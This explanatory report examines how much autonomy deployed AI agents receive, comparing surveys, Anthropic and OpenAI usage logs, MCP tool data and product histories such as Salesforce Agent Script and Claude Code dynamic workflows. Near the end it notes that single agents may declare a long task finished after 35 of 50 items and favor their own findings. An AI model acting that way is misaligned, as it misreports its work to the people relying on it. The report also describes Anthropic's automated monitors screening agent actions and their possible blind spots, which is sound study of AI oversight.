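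The questionnaire results in the main paper come from 86 respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use. The paper leaves out the other 220, most of them because they did not state what stage their system had reached. Nearly every question was optional, and only 111 people answered that one. Some questions have even fewer answers. The question about steps, which produced the figure in the paper's abstract, has 60.

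Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had built structured workflows. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints.

"Structured" can still leave the model a good deal of freedom. One mixed system helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval and get them accepted. Its developers fixed the sequence of subtasks, but the model works freely within each one. So 16 of 20 teams fixed at least the outline, but the share of systems in which the model has no control over what happens next may be much lower.

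The sample of 20 teams is also small. If it were a random sample of all deployed systems, a standard 95% interval for the true share would run from about 58% to 92%. That interval is too narrow, because Pan and colleagues used snowball sampling. They started with teams at large technology companies in their own professional network, then used early findings to decide whom to approach next. Teams that share contacts and go to the same events have probably read the same advice and copied some of the same designs, so they provide less information than 20 independent teams would. If they provided only as much as ten independent teams, the interval would run from about 49% to 94%. Neither interval accounts for the companies that refused to take part.

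The study's results varied with who was asked. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their agent software in-house, but 61% of the questionnaire's respondents with deployed systems used a ready-made framework, even though the same researchers gathered both sets of answers in the same year.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat their results as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of prevalence. The interviews are good evidence that structured designs were common among established teams in 2025, but poor evidence for 80% or any other particular figure. They are also about a year old. The newest models the teams named were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the time horizons METR measures have grown many times over since then.

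### Why builders limit autonomy

The teams' main reason is reliability. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, which makes them hard to test. Three teams tried to fit their agents into the automated tests their companies run on software changes, but hadn't found a method that worked. Building new tests is also slow. One team spent months building its first 40 or so test scenarios and another six months getting to roughly 100.

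In many jobs, the team also learns too late whether the agent was right. A system that migrates code can compile and test the result immediately, but agents that handle insurance work get their real feedback only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Without prompt feedback, an agent has little chance to correct its mistakes, so it makes sense for builders to set the steps in advance and have a person check the output.

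Speed and cost seem to matter less, although teams do limit steps or model calls to control both. Response times of minutes or longer were acceptable to 66% of the respondents who answered a question on the subject, and only about four of 27 called slowness a serious obstacle to deployment. Several interviewed teams considered the price of model calls negligible next to the wages of the doctors and engineers their systems assist.

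Teams also limit their agents for security reasons. Six teams allow their agents only to read data. Three run them in a sandbox, a copy of the environment in which mistakes do no harm, and another team lets its agent use the real tools only through a restricted layer that the team wrote. One code-migration agent writes and tests its changes in a mirrored sandbox, and software must verify them before they are merged. All of these are limits on permissions, so some of what Pan and colleagues describe as bounded autonomy has little to do with who wrote the control flow.

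When Pan and colleagues include systems from the same questionnaire that haven't reached users, a larger share run for tens of steps or without any limit. They conclude that builders deliberately reduce autonomy for production. The interviews support that conclusion, but the questionnaire recorded each system only once, so the same pattern would appear if the less restricted prototypes never reached users or if newer projects started with fewer restrictions.

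*Measuring Agents in Production* covers systems that reached users and doesn't measure which of them work better, so its lay summary goes too far in stating that "the best agents are deliberately simple". Of the respondents who had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but the percentages suggest that this was about ten people out of twelve.

### Few steps are not the same as fixed steps

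According to the abstract, 68% of deployed agents execute at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Of the 60 respondents, about 28 (47%) chose "four or fewer" and 13 chose "ten or fewer". Another ten chose "tens", four reported no limit, and the remaining five must have chosen something between tens and no limit. The paper gives the threshold both as "at most 10" and as "fewer than 10". "At most 10" is correct, because the answer option was "ten or fewer".

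Pan and colleagues sum up this result by writing that teams "use static workflows". That doesn't follow, because the question was about how many steps can run until the system requires input from a user. Who chose those steps is a separate matter, as four versions of the shop's refund system show:

| Refund system | Who chose the order of steps | Steps before a person is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent investigates a disputed order, then waits for staff to approve payment | The model | 8 |
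| Agent works through a backlog of disputes overnight | The model | Hundreds |
| Workflow labels a message, checks the rules and queues the case for staff | Developers | 4 |
| Workflow runs 20 set steps and pays the refund | Developers | No human checkpoint |

The 68% would include the agent that plans freely for eight steps and then waits for approval, but not the 20-step workflow, which is far more rigid.

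Agents doing routine office work normally have short runs. The agents in AgentOrch averaged fewer than five model calls per run, so most of those runs would probably fall in the "ten or fewer" group if a person reviewed the result afterwards.

The question also asked about steps before "user input", but the paper reports the answers as steps before "human intervention". About 40% of the deployed systems serve outside customers. A support agent that makes three tool calls, replies and waits for the customer's next message has a very low step count, but the customer isn't supervising it. For a few systems, the "user" is another program. A run may also be short because the job needs few steps. The next question in the questionnaire was about what determines the number of steps, and the possible answers included the complexity of the problem and preset limits.

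The 68% does support the claim that long runs without any human input were uncommon among these systems in 2025. With 60 answers, the confidence interval is about 56% to 79%, subject to the same doubts about sampling. The 20 interviews, though fewer, are better evidence about who controls the order of steps, because the researchers asked each team how its system was put together.

### Other surveys that ask about design

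Few of the larger surveys ask about control flow. One exception is *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that draws on a November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers at US companies. Only 16% of deployments at large companies and 27% at startups met the report's definition of a true agent, which is close to Anthropic's. Most deployments were workflows with a fixed sequence or a routing step around a single model call, which is simpler than much of what Pan and colleagues found.

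Menlo has invested in Anthropic and gains when companies spend more on AI. A low count of agents makes the market look less developed, but it could also help an investor argue that most of the growth is still to come. The report also describes its sample as limited to US enterprises, so the source of the startup figure is unclear.

For *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, ChapsVision, which sells agent software, surveyed 740 senior leaders in March 2026 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. It placed each company's most advanced deployment on a scale of six types, from a chatbot to several cooperating agents, with "AI + Workflow (prescribed paths)" in between. Of the leaders, 51% reported agents in live production, but only 24% had deployed a system that met ChapsVision's standard for a true agent. 13% thought they could easily tell a real agent from a chatbot sold as one.

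The report carelessly uses the same figure for two different measures. A chart gives 76% as the share with agents in live production, while the text gives 76% as the share of companies that consider themselves "scaling" or "mature". The gap between what leaders claim and what they have deployed is too large for this inconsistency to explain, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

| Survey | Period | What it counts | Result |
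|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | April to November 2025 | Interviewed systems | 16 of 20 structured, 1 unconstrained |
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | Deployments | 16% true agents at large companies, 27% at startups |
| ChapsVision | March 2026 | Companies, by most advanced deployment | 24% with true agents in production |

ChapsVision's 24% counts companies that use any agents, while Menlo's 16% measures the share of systems that are agents. A company with one agent and fifty workflows would count as an agent user for ChapsVision but score about 2% on Menlo's measure. ChapsVision's figure would therefore probably be higher even if nothing had changed in the four months between the two.

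Both surveys also require mixed systems to be put in one category or the other, so an executive could reasonably report the insurance-approval system as either type. The surveys support the claim that pure agents were a minority of business deployments up to early 2026, but they can't show how many of the remaining systems left part of the control flow to a model.

### What adoption figures count

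The surveys that ask only whether a company uses agents disagree far more. Harrison Chase's company, LangChain, received 1,340 responses to a public survey between 18 November and 2 December 2025. According to its report, *State of Agent Engineering*, 57.3% of respondents had agents in production, up from 51% a year earlier. But *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), a blog post from the same weeks, cites a McKinsey survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents had agents beyond the pilot stage.

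Both figures may be accurate. McKinsey's leaves out off-the-shelf tools, so a company that has bought an agent for its support desk may not count. LangChain's respondents are an unusual group, with 63% working in technology and 49% at companies with fewer than 100 people. A public survey by a maker of agent software will also mostly attract people already interested in agents. LangChain's findings don't cover who determines the order of steps, though many respondents could probably have answered that question, since 62% have tracing that lets them inspect individual steps and tool calls.

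Sellers' surveys of executives need even more caution. In CrewAI's *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026), 65% of 500 senior leaders said their companies use AI agents, while 81% said their companies have fully adopted agentic AI or are actively scaling it. It is hard to see how more companies could be scaling agents than using them, unless the respondents took "agentic AI" to mean something broader than "agents". Even the academic study has a similar problem, because its questionnaire covered any system that respondents would call an agent, "agentic" or an assistant.

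Answers also vary with the respondent's job. *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a survey by the monitoring-software vendor Monte Carlo, covered 260 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees, 165 of them engineers and other builders. Among leaders, 62% reported having automated rollbacks or kill switches for their agents, compared with 52% of builders. Builders were also more likely to learn of problems from customer complaints. A survey of executives alone will therefore tend to overstate how well controlled their companies' systems are.

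### Whether a person must approve

More surveys cover human approval than control flow, and until mid-2026 they mostly found caution. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review's research arm surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in a study sponsored by Workato and Amazon. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore uses. *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey by the software company Dynatrace, which found that people verify more than two thirds of agents' decisions. Most of the teams surveyed were building both autonomous and human-supervised agents, depending on the task and the risk.

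The line between the two often depends on how much harm an error could do. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reported on a survey by Splunk, another maker of monitoring software, of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. About 62% frequently rely on agents to find out why a system broke, but about a quarter never let an agent write new code. In LangChain's survey, by contrast, coding agents were by far the most common answer to what people use every day. The results probably differ because Splunk's questions concerned the upkeep of live systems, where a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour but a bad change can take the service down.

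In August 2026, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were working to allow it within a year. That was down from 75% in July. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) also reports that the proportion expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

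August's survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of them had no autonomous agents, so the 56% describes about 118 companies. With random samples, a fall of 19 points would be unlikely to occur by chance, even if July's survey had reached only 30 such companies. The mix of respondents doesn't explain the fall either. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but they were more permissive than average in both months, so their larger share should have raised the figure. Among them alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

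Even so, one month's change is weak evidence. Each month VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and a different headline or mailing could have changed who responded. The 56% also combines 32% who already allow such changes with 24% who are only working towards it, and companies can drop a plan much more easily than a running system. An earlier report, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), put the share at two thirds of 157 enterprises. If that included companies without agents, the comparable figure for August is 47%.

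If companies really are pulling back, they have good reason to. Among the August respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or model feature pass those tests and then fail a customer within the past year. But Plumb notes that the data don't establish what made companies more cautious.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. Also in August 2026, Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reported on 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada. Caylent sells cloud services, including agent systems. The 98% are those who could name some condition under which they would let agents change live systems, such as a person quickly approving each change. VentureBeat asked what companies do without human review now and what they plan to do without it within a year, so the same company could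 truthfully be among both Caylent's 98% and VentureBeat's 42%.

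## Usage logs: how much independence agents are given

Companies that run AI models keep logs of what the models do, and these don't depend on what a survey respondent means by "agent". The most detailed published analysis of such logs is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on Claude Code and the company's public API. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but nearly all the work is programming. The API, through which thousands of customers' own programs call Claude, covers a much wider range of uses, but Anthropic can examine only one tool call at a time there.

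Anthropic's study defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This is broader than Schluntz and Zhang's 2024 definition, because a fixed workflow also qualifies if the model can call a tool in one of its steps.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts work on a prompt and ends when Claude finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, but has declined somewhat since mid-January.

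A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If the longest 0.1% of turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would contain one, but a small group of heavy users probably accounts for most of them.

Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence. Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns for the same work, while harder tasks lengthen them. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain the recent decline. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

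All these figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts. They exclude unattended jobs, such as those a script starts overnight, which probably include some of the longest runs.

### Approval and interruption

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

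Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how closely people are watching. In the 91% of turns that experienced users don't interrupt, the logs don't distinguish those who read every step from those who weren't watching. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The comparison is also affected by who keeps using the tool, since people who dislike it rarely stay for 750 sessions.

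Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to request credentials or access, and 11% to get approval or confirmation. These stops act as human checkpoints that no developer coded, but they depend on the model recognising when it should ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

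### What the API calls show

For the public API, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the underlying data, so Claude read each call, along with the instructions and conversation that preceded it, and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the system appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic set no criteria for the levels in between and treats the scores as a way to compare actions. It then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

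Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from systems with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

The 73% figure probably overstates how often people steer the work. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's grading by hand on internal data. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, it might make this mistake when a program sends the model a person's message to moderate. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 describes automated use as dominant in API traffic, which would make this kind of error easy to make. The figure may also miss some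 human involvement, since a customer's staff might review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

These figures can't separate workflows from agents, which is their main limitation. Anthropic has no reliable way to link API calls into a session, and it can't see how its customers have designed their systems. In the refund example, the step-by-step agent makes a tool call to look up an order. A workflow whose second step lets the model look up orders and do nothing else would produce an almost identical call. The fixed refund workflow wouldn't appear in the sample because its model makes no tool calls, as ordinary code looks up the order and pays the customer.

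The autonomy score doesn't show whether a model or a developer chose the steps. The highest-scoring groups of actions include routine checks on the health of a computer system (8.0), automatic meeting reminders (7.6) and monitoring email for urgent messages (7.5). They score high because nobody is directing them at the time, but a developer could easily build any of them as a fixed workflow that runs on a timer.

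### Counting systems, runs or calls

Even if Anthropic could tell the two designs apart, the answer would depend on what it counted. Suppose a firm has nine workflows and one agent. Each workflow runs 1,000 times a day, with 4 model calls per run. The agent runs 200 times a day, with 300 calls per run.

| Unit | Workflows | Agent | Workflows' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Runs per day | 9,000 | 200 | 98% |
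| Model calls per day | 36,000 | 60,000 | 37.5% |

A survey of the firm's deployments would find that almost all of them are workflows, even though an agent generates most of the traffic the firm sends to its model supplier. Menlo's finding that only 16% of deployments at large companies are true agents is therefore compatible with agents making most of the calls.

The workflows' share is even smaller when measured by the amount of text, because an agent resends its history with every call. If each step adds 500 tokens, the agent's average call contains about 75,000. If a workflow's call contains 2,000, the workflows account for less than 2% of the models' input.

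Run length also affects trends. If the agent's runs doubled in length to 600 calls, the workflows' share of calls would fall from 37.5% to 23%, even though the firm had built nothing new and served no more customers.

Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many tool calls in sequence, such as repeated edits to files. If each software task took 30 tool calls and every other task took five, software could make up half the calls but only one in seven tasks. Counting calls is still sensible for studying harmful actions, because each call could do damage, but it is a poor guide to what businesses choose to build.

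### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's later study of Claude Code, published in June 2026, comes closer to measuring who determines the steps. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

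On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around 10 actions, and sometimes over 100. Prompts led to about 8 actions when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

A coding session of this kind resembles a mixed system in which a person supplies the outline in conversation instead of writing it in code beforehand. Claude chooses the steps but gets a new instruction every ten actions or so. It would count as an agent under any of the definitions in the first section, but it has far less independence than a system that pursues a goal for days on its own.

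Users who knew more about the task got longer stretches of work from each prompt. Sessions that Claude rated as novice averaged about five actions per prompt, and expert sessions about 12. The gap shrank but remained after Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. Precise instructions seem to let the model do more before the user has to prompt it again.

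The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Nobody answers questions during those runs, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions across all of Claude Code than in these averages. The classifications again depend on how a model read the transcripts. Anthropic has since let outside research groups analyze roughly 250,000 Claude.ai or Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, and it gave up any say over their conclusions except on privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy. This allows some independent checking for those two products.

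### Agents doing AI research

The highest published levels of delegation come from AI companies' own research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. It used a list of research tasks and a scale of automation from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is level 4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and found no work at level 5.

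The share was under 1% in February. The reports also give a figure of more than 90% but describe it differently. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that AI collaborated with humans on more than 90% of the research, while Mint describes the 90% as work in which AI either collaborates or leads. Mint's version must be right if the levels don't overlap, because 90% and 26% add up to more than 100%.

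In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic doesn't have people approve each action, which would be impossible at that scale. Instead, software screens every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about 21,000, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

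These agents would score low on a measure of human approval, but software checks each action before they take it, and Anthropic wrote that check as fixed control flow around the agents. The block rate of one in 47,000 is not enough to judge whether the check is good enough, because the agents may rarely attempt anything harmful or the software may miss most of the harmful actions they attempt.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures time instead. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its humans worked. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This matches the division of labour in Claude Code, but counting tokens exaggerates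 it, because a decision to abandon a project takes a sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines.

### Published tools and products

Researchers outside the AI companies have to work from what developers publish. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Stein used a model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email.

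Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. (The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%.) But they made up only 36% of the tools developers had published, so the result depends on what is counted, as it does in the invented firm.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. One download may lead to ten thousand tool calls or none, and setting up a coding agent on a new virtual machine can add another download. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers, the packages that contain the tools, to download figures. The figures also leave out ready-made connectors in products such as Claude.ai, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

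The growth in action tools is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because most actions, such as editing a file, can be undone. But the number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. More developers could now give a model access to other people's money, though the count doesn't measure how many have.

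Stein also compares the mix of work across several providers. The table shows the share that falls under computer and mathematical occupations:

| Source | Period | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | January to September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent | July to October 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
| Claude API | November 2025 | Usage | 51.7% |
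| OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models | May to November 2025 | Tokens | 58.0% |
| Published MCP tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | Tools | 65.8% |
| Published MCP tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |

This spread partly reflects real differences between a browser agent and an API for programmers, and partly the units used. Programming produces long exchanges, so it makes up a larger share of tokens than of queries. On OpenRouter, tool calling accounted for about 15% of tokens by late 2025.

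None of these sources records who decided the order of steps. Stein states that an agent's autonomy depends on how developers configure the system, regardless of which tools the agent has.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products instead of tools. It documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, typically workflow builders in which individual steps can contain agents. Large software companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow therefore sell mixed systems as a standard product.

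The Index rates autonomy on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Chat assistants that wait for the next prompt are at levels 1 to 3. The five browser agents are at levels 4 and 5, and two of them give users no way to intervene once a task has begun. Enterprise platforms change level between design and use. A person sets the triggers, actions and limits by hand, but on six of the platforms the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. A new email or database change can start it, and it then works without human involvement.

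Like Anthropic's autonomy score, the scale measures human involvement during the run, so a completely fixed workflow that starts when an email arrives would also be at level 5, with the user as an observer. The Index cannot show how common agents are, because Staufer and colleagues included only products with at least level 2 autonomy and excluded systems that companies build for internal use.

Its information on controls is more useful. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to do so. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

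### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If that is right, people could make agents much more independent by changing their own settings and habits, without any improvement in the models.

Its first argument is that the longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly. If the models' abilities had been the limit, each new release should have produced a jump. However, the chart shows a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and Anthropic improves the product itself daily. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, also points to a rebound in turn length when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which is the sort of jump that smooth growth would rule out.

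The second argument rests on data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More independence evidently didn't ruin the results, but the models also improved over those months. Staff may have been granting autonomy about as fast as the models became able to handle it, in which case there would be no overhang.

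Anthropic also compares METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The gap could be zero, because if Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it does about five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn.

OpenAI's records provide a better test, because its researchers know the models well and have strong reasons to delegate. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. (Fortune (2026) describes these as tasks that took agents four to eight hours, but OpenAI sorted them by estimated human time.) If the models had much unused ability, interventions would probably be far less common at OpenAI.

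Not every intervention corrects a mistake. In Claude Code, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% came from users who had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task, and a more capable model wouldn't prevent these. Similarly, when Claude stops to request a password, it is limited by its permissions rather than its capability.

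The strongest evidence for an overhang is how much people differ in their use of similar tools. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day in mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Differences in their work must explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Experts also get more than twice as many actions out of each prompt as novices, so novices are often limited by the instructions they give. Giving their agents more autonomy might not help by itself, since only 15% of novice sessions ended in success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

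Some overhang among ordinary users is likely, but the logs don't show how large it is. Measuring it would require an experiment in which people do the same tasks with the same model, some approving each action and others approving only the result. Claude's share of Anthropic's research leadership rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that doesn't show the size of the overhang either, because the company may have been reducing an existing overhang, adopting better models, or both.

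Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from a model's capability. A shop might require staff approval for refunds above $200 even if its model had never made a mistake, because it wants a particular person to be responsible for the money. The word "overhang" can also obscure such decisions by suggesting that developers just haven't granted the unused autonomy yet.

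## Case reports: products that combine or exchange the two designs

Unlike counts of systems from surveys and logs, a product's history can show why its builders moved decisions from a model into code or from code to a model. In the cases below, Salesforce and Microsoft took decisions away from the model. Anthropic let the model write workflows that people used to write, and OpenAI launched a tool for drawing workflows and then withdrew it.

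| Date | Product | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Developers can script steps that the model used to choose | Reliability, cost, and audits in regulated industries |
| October 2025 to November 2026 | OpenAI Agent Builder | OpenAI launched a visual workflow tool, then withdrew it | None given for the withdrawal |
| May 2026 | Claude Code | The model can write a script that directs many agents | More capable models, and the failures of single agents on long tasks |
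| July 2026 | Microsoft's network operations system | Software turns repeated agent runs into fixed procedures | Cost |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies concerned, and companies seldom publish their failures. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looks at agents in banks, utilities, factories and shops, and warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. In one of his examples, 88% of trial AI projects at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie had never come into wide use, which gives an idea of what goes unreported. A team that scripted its agent, saw no benefit and reversed the change would have little reason to write about it. The cases can show that a design can work and what its builders wanted from it, but not how often other teams would succeed with it.

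### Salesforce scripts part of Agentforce

In the earlier version of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents, the model made every decision during the conversation, starting with which subagent should handle a request. A Salesforce guide for software architects describes the problems this caused. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls: one to pick a subagent, one to pick an action and one to write the reply. Longer tasks took five or more. The platform kept no record of completed steps, so an agent could send customers back to a step they had already finished. Identical requests could also follow different paths, so a bank could not prove to an auditor that it had followed a set procedure for a particular loan.

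Salesforce (2025) introduced Agent Script, a language for writing agents, in October 2025, and its rebuilt platform became generally available in February 2026. An agent written in Agent Script contains both logic and prompts. The platform runs the logic as ordinary code and calls the model only when it reaches a prompt.

Developers can also attach a condition to a tool. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the transfer tool is hidden from the model until code has checked the accounts, the amount and the limit. The shop in the refund example could likewise hide its refund tool until code has compared the delivery date with the 30-day limit. OpenAI's sample code from the first section had no such check. With such a check, the model could still direct the conversation freely.

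Scripted steps bring programming errors of their own, and Salesforce is frank about several of them:

- Code that runs before the model's turn runs again after every tool call. If a developer puts an email there, the customer may get several for one message.
- A tool stays available after use unless the developer closes it, so the model may call it repeatedly.
- If the model itself sets the variable that unlocks a tool, the lock is only as reliable as the model.
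- When an action's output goes straight to the user, the platform leaves the loop at once and skips any checks that should follow the model's reply.

The last of these is the most worrying, because Salesforce recommends the same place in the script for enforcing business rules. If a check must run, Salesforce advises developers to move it to the start of the next subagent.

Some of Salesforce's reasons for the change may last longer than others. The trade site Salesforce Ben reports the company's view that 90% consistency is not good enough in financial services or health care. Better models could raise that figure, and cheaper ones would weaken the argument from cost. Salesforce itself, in a post on why models need scripts, expects agents to "graduate" from scripted controls eventually. But a more capable model wouldn't remove the need for an audit trail. A bank that must show it checked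 the balance before every transfer can get that assurance from code, but not from a model that nearly always checks. Regulated businesses will therefore probably keep using scripts even after models become more reliable.

### OpenAI withdraws Agent Builder

OpenAI released Agent Builder on 6 October 2025, the same month as Agent Script, according to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry. Developers placed boxes on a canvas and joined them with lines that controlled the order of the steps, as OpenAI's *Node reference* explains. On 3 June 2026 the company announced that it was winding the product down and would shut it down on 30 November.

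In a notice added to the top of *Introducing AgentKit*, OpenAI recommends its code library for agents to users whose workflows should continue as code. For work that people can better describe in ordinary language, it recommends Workspace Agents in ChatGPT. This is not a victory of agents over workflows, since developers can still have fixed steps, although they have to write them in code.

OpenAI gave no reason in the notice. It closed Evals, a product for testing models, at the same time, so low use or a broader effort to cut products could explain the decision just as well as improvements in the models could.

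### Claude Code writes its own scripts

Anthropic launched dynamic workflows in Claude Code on 28 May 2026 as a research preview, as Reworked reported, and has since made them generally available. When a user asks for a workflow, Claude writes a short JavaScript program for that task. A separate runtime executes the program in the background, and the program starts subagents that do the work.

The sample script in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* checks every part of a website's code for missing login checks. If the shop wanted to review the refunds it refused last month, a script of the same shape would look roughly like this:

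```
refusals = agent("List last month's refused refunds.")

reviews = for each refusal, in parallel:
    agent("Check whether the shop's rules allowed this refund.")

return every review that finished
```

If the first subagent finds 300 refusals, the script starts 300 more subagents, running at most 16 at a time by default. Code counts the refusals, so no model can decide after the 35th that the job is done. Each subagent still runs its own agent loop during its review, so it could catch a split order.

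Only the subagents can open files or run commands, not the script itself. The runtime also blocks the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that an interrupted run makes the same calls when the user restarts it. A run can start at most 1,000 agents in total, which limits the damage from a runaway loop. Most runs should be far smaller, since the model's default guidance in Claude Code is to aim for fewer than ten.

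In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria describe three ways a single agent can fail on long jobs. It may handle 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the job finished. It tends to favor its own findings when checking them. It can also lose track of a constraint such as "don't do X" when software summarizes its growing history. A script deals with the first problem by counting the items in code, as Qi and colleagues recommend. Separate agents with short histories and narrow tasks should reduce the other two, although Shihipar and Bidasaria give no measurements of the effect.

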